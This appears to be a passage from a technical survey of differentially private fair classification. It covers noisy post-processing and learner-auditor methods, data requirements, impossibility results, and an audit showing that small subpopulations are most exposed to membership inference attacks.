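The extra error depends on the size of the whole dataset, and the extra gap depends on the size of the smallest cell. The second formula applies only if n_min × ε is more than 4 × ln(4K/β). With five groups, β = 0.05 and ε = 1, the smallest cell needs more than 24 people. The employer's smallest cell has 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Limiting the extra gap to 0.05 would take about 980 people in that cell. These are worst-case figures, and the typical error of 0.12 calculated above is a better guide to the likely result.

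The method also has to use group membership for every decision, which may be illegal. Its guarantee is only relative to the same kind of adjustment done without privacy, and that adjustment may be less accurate than the best fair classifier.

### Adding noise to the game between learner and auditor

The other method adds privacy to the game of Agarwal and colleagues, in which an auditor raises the penalties on the fairness constraints that a learner's classifiers break. The auditor now adds Laplace noise to every gap it measures. The learner picks a classifier at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as a classifier's loss rises, so it usually picks a good one. The final classifier doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

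Write q_min for the smallest cell's share of the data. The method's error exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2ν, and its gap exceeds the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. Apart from logarithms and a factor for the flexibility of the family of classifiers, ν grows like

(B/q_min) × √(K/(n × ε)).

Suppose the employer goes from comparing two equal groups, where the smallest cell holds 5 per cent of the data, to comparing the five groups of the running example, where it holds 0.2 per cent. The extra groups multiply ν by √2.5, or about 1.6, and the smaller cell multiplies it by 25. If applicants keep arriving in the same proportions, the employer needs 2.5 times as many to offset the extra groups and 625 times as many to offset the smaller cell.

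With privacy, raising B, the cap on the auditor's penalties, reduces the fairness gap but also lowers accuracy. A larger B requires more rounds, and because each round uses the data again, every round then needs more noise. Without privacy, the extra rounds only increase running time.

With 10,000 people, five groups, B = 5, linear rules on nine features, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the paper's formula allows only about two rounds. Even with so few rounds, the auditor would add noise of scale 12 to gaps that can't be larger than 1.

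Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods on data about crime in roughly 2,000 US communities. The group adjustments achieved good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful levels of privacy, while the game did not. They calculated that the game would give the same results at reasonable values of ε with ten times as much data.

### Why knowing the group makes privacy cheaper

A classifier that may use group membership can do better in the private game. Suppose it only has to equalize false positive rates, and the available rules include "select exactly the members of group a" and "select everyone except group a". The learner can then repair a gap by mixing in a little of one of these rules, with a limited increase in errors. A modest penalty is enough to make this repair worthwhile, so B can equal the number of groups, K. The extra gap becomes 2ν, without the 1/B term, so B no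 longer controls a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. However, setting B = K makes ν grow faster with the number of groups, and going from two to five groups multiplies ν by about 4.

Jagielski and colleagues also show that the best achievable error is easier to estimate privately when the classifier can use group membership. Suppose an employer that cannot use it has two rules, "select nobody" and "select everyone with feature U". The second rule is more accurate, and its gap in false positive rates is 0.01, exactly the tolerance. If one person's group changes and the gap rises to 0.0102, the employer can use the second rule only 98 per cent of the time and must otherwise select nobody, which removes 2 per cent of that rule's advantage in accuracy.

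An attribute-aware employer could close the extra gap of 0.0002 by changing the decision for about one person. In general, one person can change the best achievable error by an amount of order 1/(γ × n) if the classifier is attribute-blind and 1/n if it is attribute-aware, where γ is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, one person's effect is about 100 times larger in the attribute-blind case, so an algorithm that publishes this error privately must add about 100 times as much noise.

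Withholding group membership from a classifier can therefore conflict with keeping that information private. The US bans separate cutoff scores by race, so an employer that wants to protect its applicants' data cannot use the methods that give up less accuracy or fairness for privacy.

### How much data private fairness needs

*The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) studies how much data it takes to be within α of both the best accuracy and the required fairness. The table compares its results with those for the game of Jagielski and colleagues. Every formula must also be divided by ε, and the first three multiplied by the VC dimension of the rules. The last column omits constants and logarithms, so it is useful only for comparison.

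| Result | Data needed grows like | For K = 5, α = 0.05 and q_min = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Private game, in Alabi's comparison | K³/(α² × q_min²) | 12.5 billion |
| Alabi's iterative method | K⁴/α³ | 5 million |
| Alabi's direct sampling method | K/α² | 2,000 |
| Minimum for any method, δ = 0 | K/α | 100 |
| Minimum for any method, small δ | √K/α | 45 |

The iterative method privately solves a series of simpler problems, each with its own weights on the groups' losses. It needs less data than the game when K is smaller than α/q_min², which is 12,500 in this example. The direct sampling method draws one classifier at random from all the candidates, strongly favoring better ones. It needs the least data, but for most families of classifiers nobody has shown that a computer can make the draw in a reasonable time.

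Alabi warns that the comparison with the game is imperfect because the iterative method uses a smoothed version of equalized odds and makes different assumptions about the underlying optimizer. The iterative method's formula also leaves out q_min, but group size probably still matters. Alabi averages each group's loss over the whole dataset and assumes that the fairness measure changes only gradually with that average. A true positive rate over 20 people changes 500 times as fast as an average over 10,000, so the constants omitted from the formula are probably large for a very small group.

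The minimum figures come from worst-case datasets. They imply that adding groups makes private learning harder even for the best possible algorithm, though far less than it does for the known practical methods.

### Exact fairness leaves only a lottery

Some researchers go further and conclude that privacy and fairness are incompatible. Rachel Cummings and colleagues published an impossibility result of this kind in 2019. The idea can be shown for an algorithm with δ = 0 that always returns a classifier with exactly equal true positive rates on its training data.

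- Take any classifier that the algorithm might return for some dataset. Changing one person's record can divide the probability of that result by at most e^ε, so the probability stays above zero. Changing all the records one at a time also leaves it above zero. The algorithm might therefore return this classifier for every dataset of the same size.
- The classifier must then be exactly fair on every such dataset.
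- Suppose it gives one kind of applicant a chance of 0.8 and another kind a chance of 0.3. In some dataset, all the qualified members of one group are of the first kind and all the qualified members of another group are of the second. The classifier is unfair on that dataset.

The algorithm can therefore return only lotteries that give everyone the same chance.

A tolerance alone does not solve the problem. If the gap must never exceed 0.05, the same argument forces everyone's chances to lie within 0.05 of each other. Jagielski and colleagues solve this by allowing a small probability of exceeding the tolerance. This works because the argument relies on events that are possible but almost never happen. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, the first step guarantees only that the probability is at least e^(−10,000) times its original value. An algorithm that so rarely returns an unfair classifier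 is fair for practical purposes.

In *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023) object more broadly that incompatibility results usually depend on unrealistic cases. They instead ask how much privacy can change a classifier's fairness.

### When a private classifier stays about as fair

Mangold and colleagues' argument has two steps. If two models have similar parameters, they disagree only about people whose scores are close to the decision boundary, so their error rates in each group are similar too. The noise that privacy requires also shifts the parameters less as the dataset grows. For a model with p parameters trained on n people, the difference in fairness between the private and non-private versions is at most proportional to

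√p/(n × ε).

The proof requires a training objective with a single, well-defined minimum, such as that of regularized logistic regression. With men and women as the groups and ε = 1, the difference in equalized odds was, with 99 per cent probability, at most 0.098 for a model trained on 182,339 photographs of celebrities and at most 0.0026 for one trained on 1.5 million US census records. With 10,000 census records and nothing else changed, the bound would be about 0.3, which is too loose to be useful.

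Group size does not appear directly in this bound because the noise is added to the model's parameters, not to each group's rates. Small groups can still be harmed if their members' scores lie close to the decision boundary, since a slight shift then reverses many decisions. A private version of an unfair model will also be about equally unfair.

A noisy adjustment after training can bring a private classifier close to a fairness target. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) does this for demographic parity with any number of classes. Its method trains a private classifier on labelled records and then adjusts it on a separate set of unlabelled records, adding noise to the groups' shares of the data and to each update of the class scores. Since no person is in both sets of records, the privacy guarantee for the whole process is the weaker of the two steps' guarantees, and their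 ε values are not summed.

The expected gap exceeds its target by at most a constant times (log N)/√N. The constant depends on the smaller group's share and the number of classes. Methods without privacy achieve the same bound apart from the logarithm. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where privacy noise on a group's rate shrinks faster than sampling error. On the Adult data, with about 49,000 people, the method made fewer mistakes than earlier private methods at similar or smaller gaps, for both ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.

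The method of Say and colleagues handles many classes but only two groups. They leave several protected attributes, equalized odds and attribute-blind decisions to later work, so their results provide little evidence about 60 groups or about a group with 20 qualified members.

Pannekoek and Spigler trained neural networks on the Adult data with ε = 0.1. Their results, which Watson reproduces, also suggest that privacy can do little harm to a model's performance when the dataset is large.

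| Neural network | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 0.131 |
| Private | 84.0% | 0.136 |
| Fair | 79.3% | 0.057 |
| Private and fair | 83.0% | 0.048 |

Watson concludes that privacy made the model less fair, but privacy widened the gap by only 0.005. The fair network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so it may have been less accurate than the private and fair network by chance.

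### What an audit of small subpopulations found

Overall figures can hide what happens to small groups. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, 2026) examined this with six real datasets of 1,000 to 30,448 people, some of which they grouped in more than one way, and a synthetic dataset of 2,500. They split each dataset into four subpopulations by whether people belonged to the privileged group and whether their true label was favourable.

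They measured privacy with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker guesses from a model's output whether a person was in its training data. These attacks can work because models tend to make more confident predictions about people they were trained on. The success rate is the average of the share of training members the attacker identifies and the share of other people the attacker correctly rules out, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

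The smallest subpopulations were consistently the most exposed across all three attacks, including in models trained with fairness methods. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one person's influence on the model's scores for a group is inversely proportional to the group's size, n_a. Removing one of 20 people removes a twentieth of the training data for their group, which an attacker can detect more easily than the loss of one person in 600.

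Fairness methods had no consistent effect on exposure. Agarwal and colleagues' method reduced it most for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, but did poorly on single trees and neural networks. Fairness methods changed overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, but changed accuracy in single subpopulations by up to 33 points.

Differentially private training reduced the attacks' success to within two points of guessing in most subpopulations, but its effect on accuracy varied widely. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a private random forest replaced an ordinary one, with no fairness method applied.

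| Dataset | Unprivileged, unfavourable label | Privileged, unfavourable label | Unprivileged, favourable label | Privileged, favourable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, by age | +4 | +2 | −40 | −35 |
| COMPAS, by race | +13 | +14 | −30 | −37 |
| US medical survey, by race | +2 | +5 | −25 | −33 |
| Synthetic | −25 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

On the three real datasets, the private forest gave the unfavourable label more often. It therefore became more accurate for people whose true label was unfavourable and much less accurate for people whose true label was favourable, including those in the privileged group. An employer using it would reject qualified applicants from every group far more often.

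The synthetic data show the effect of size more clearly. Unprivileged people with an unfavourable label make up only 2 per cent of that dataset, or about 50 people. They lost 25 points of accuracy, while no other subpopulation lost more than 1. They were also the only subpopulation that didn't get the full privacy benefit, because the attack's success on them stayed more than two points above guessing.

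Weaker privacy settings did not reliably restore accuracy. In another set of tests on COMPAS, raising ε from 3 to 5 reduced the losses among people with favourable labels by only 1 to 2 points. This suggests that some of the loss came from how the private forest builds its trees rather than from the amount of noise. At ε = 5, the attacks still did better than guessing on white defendants with a favourable label, with or without a fairness method.

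Private training often narrowed the measured gaps between groups. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute much of this narrowing to accuracy falling in every group, a form of levelling down.
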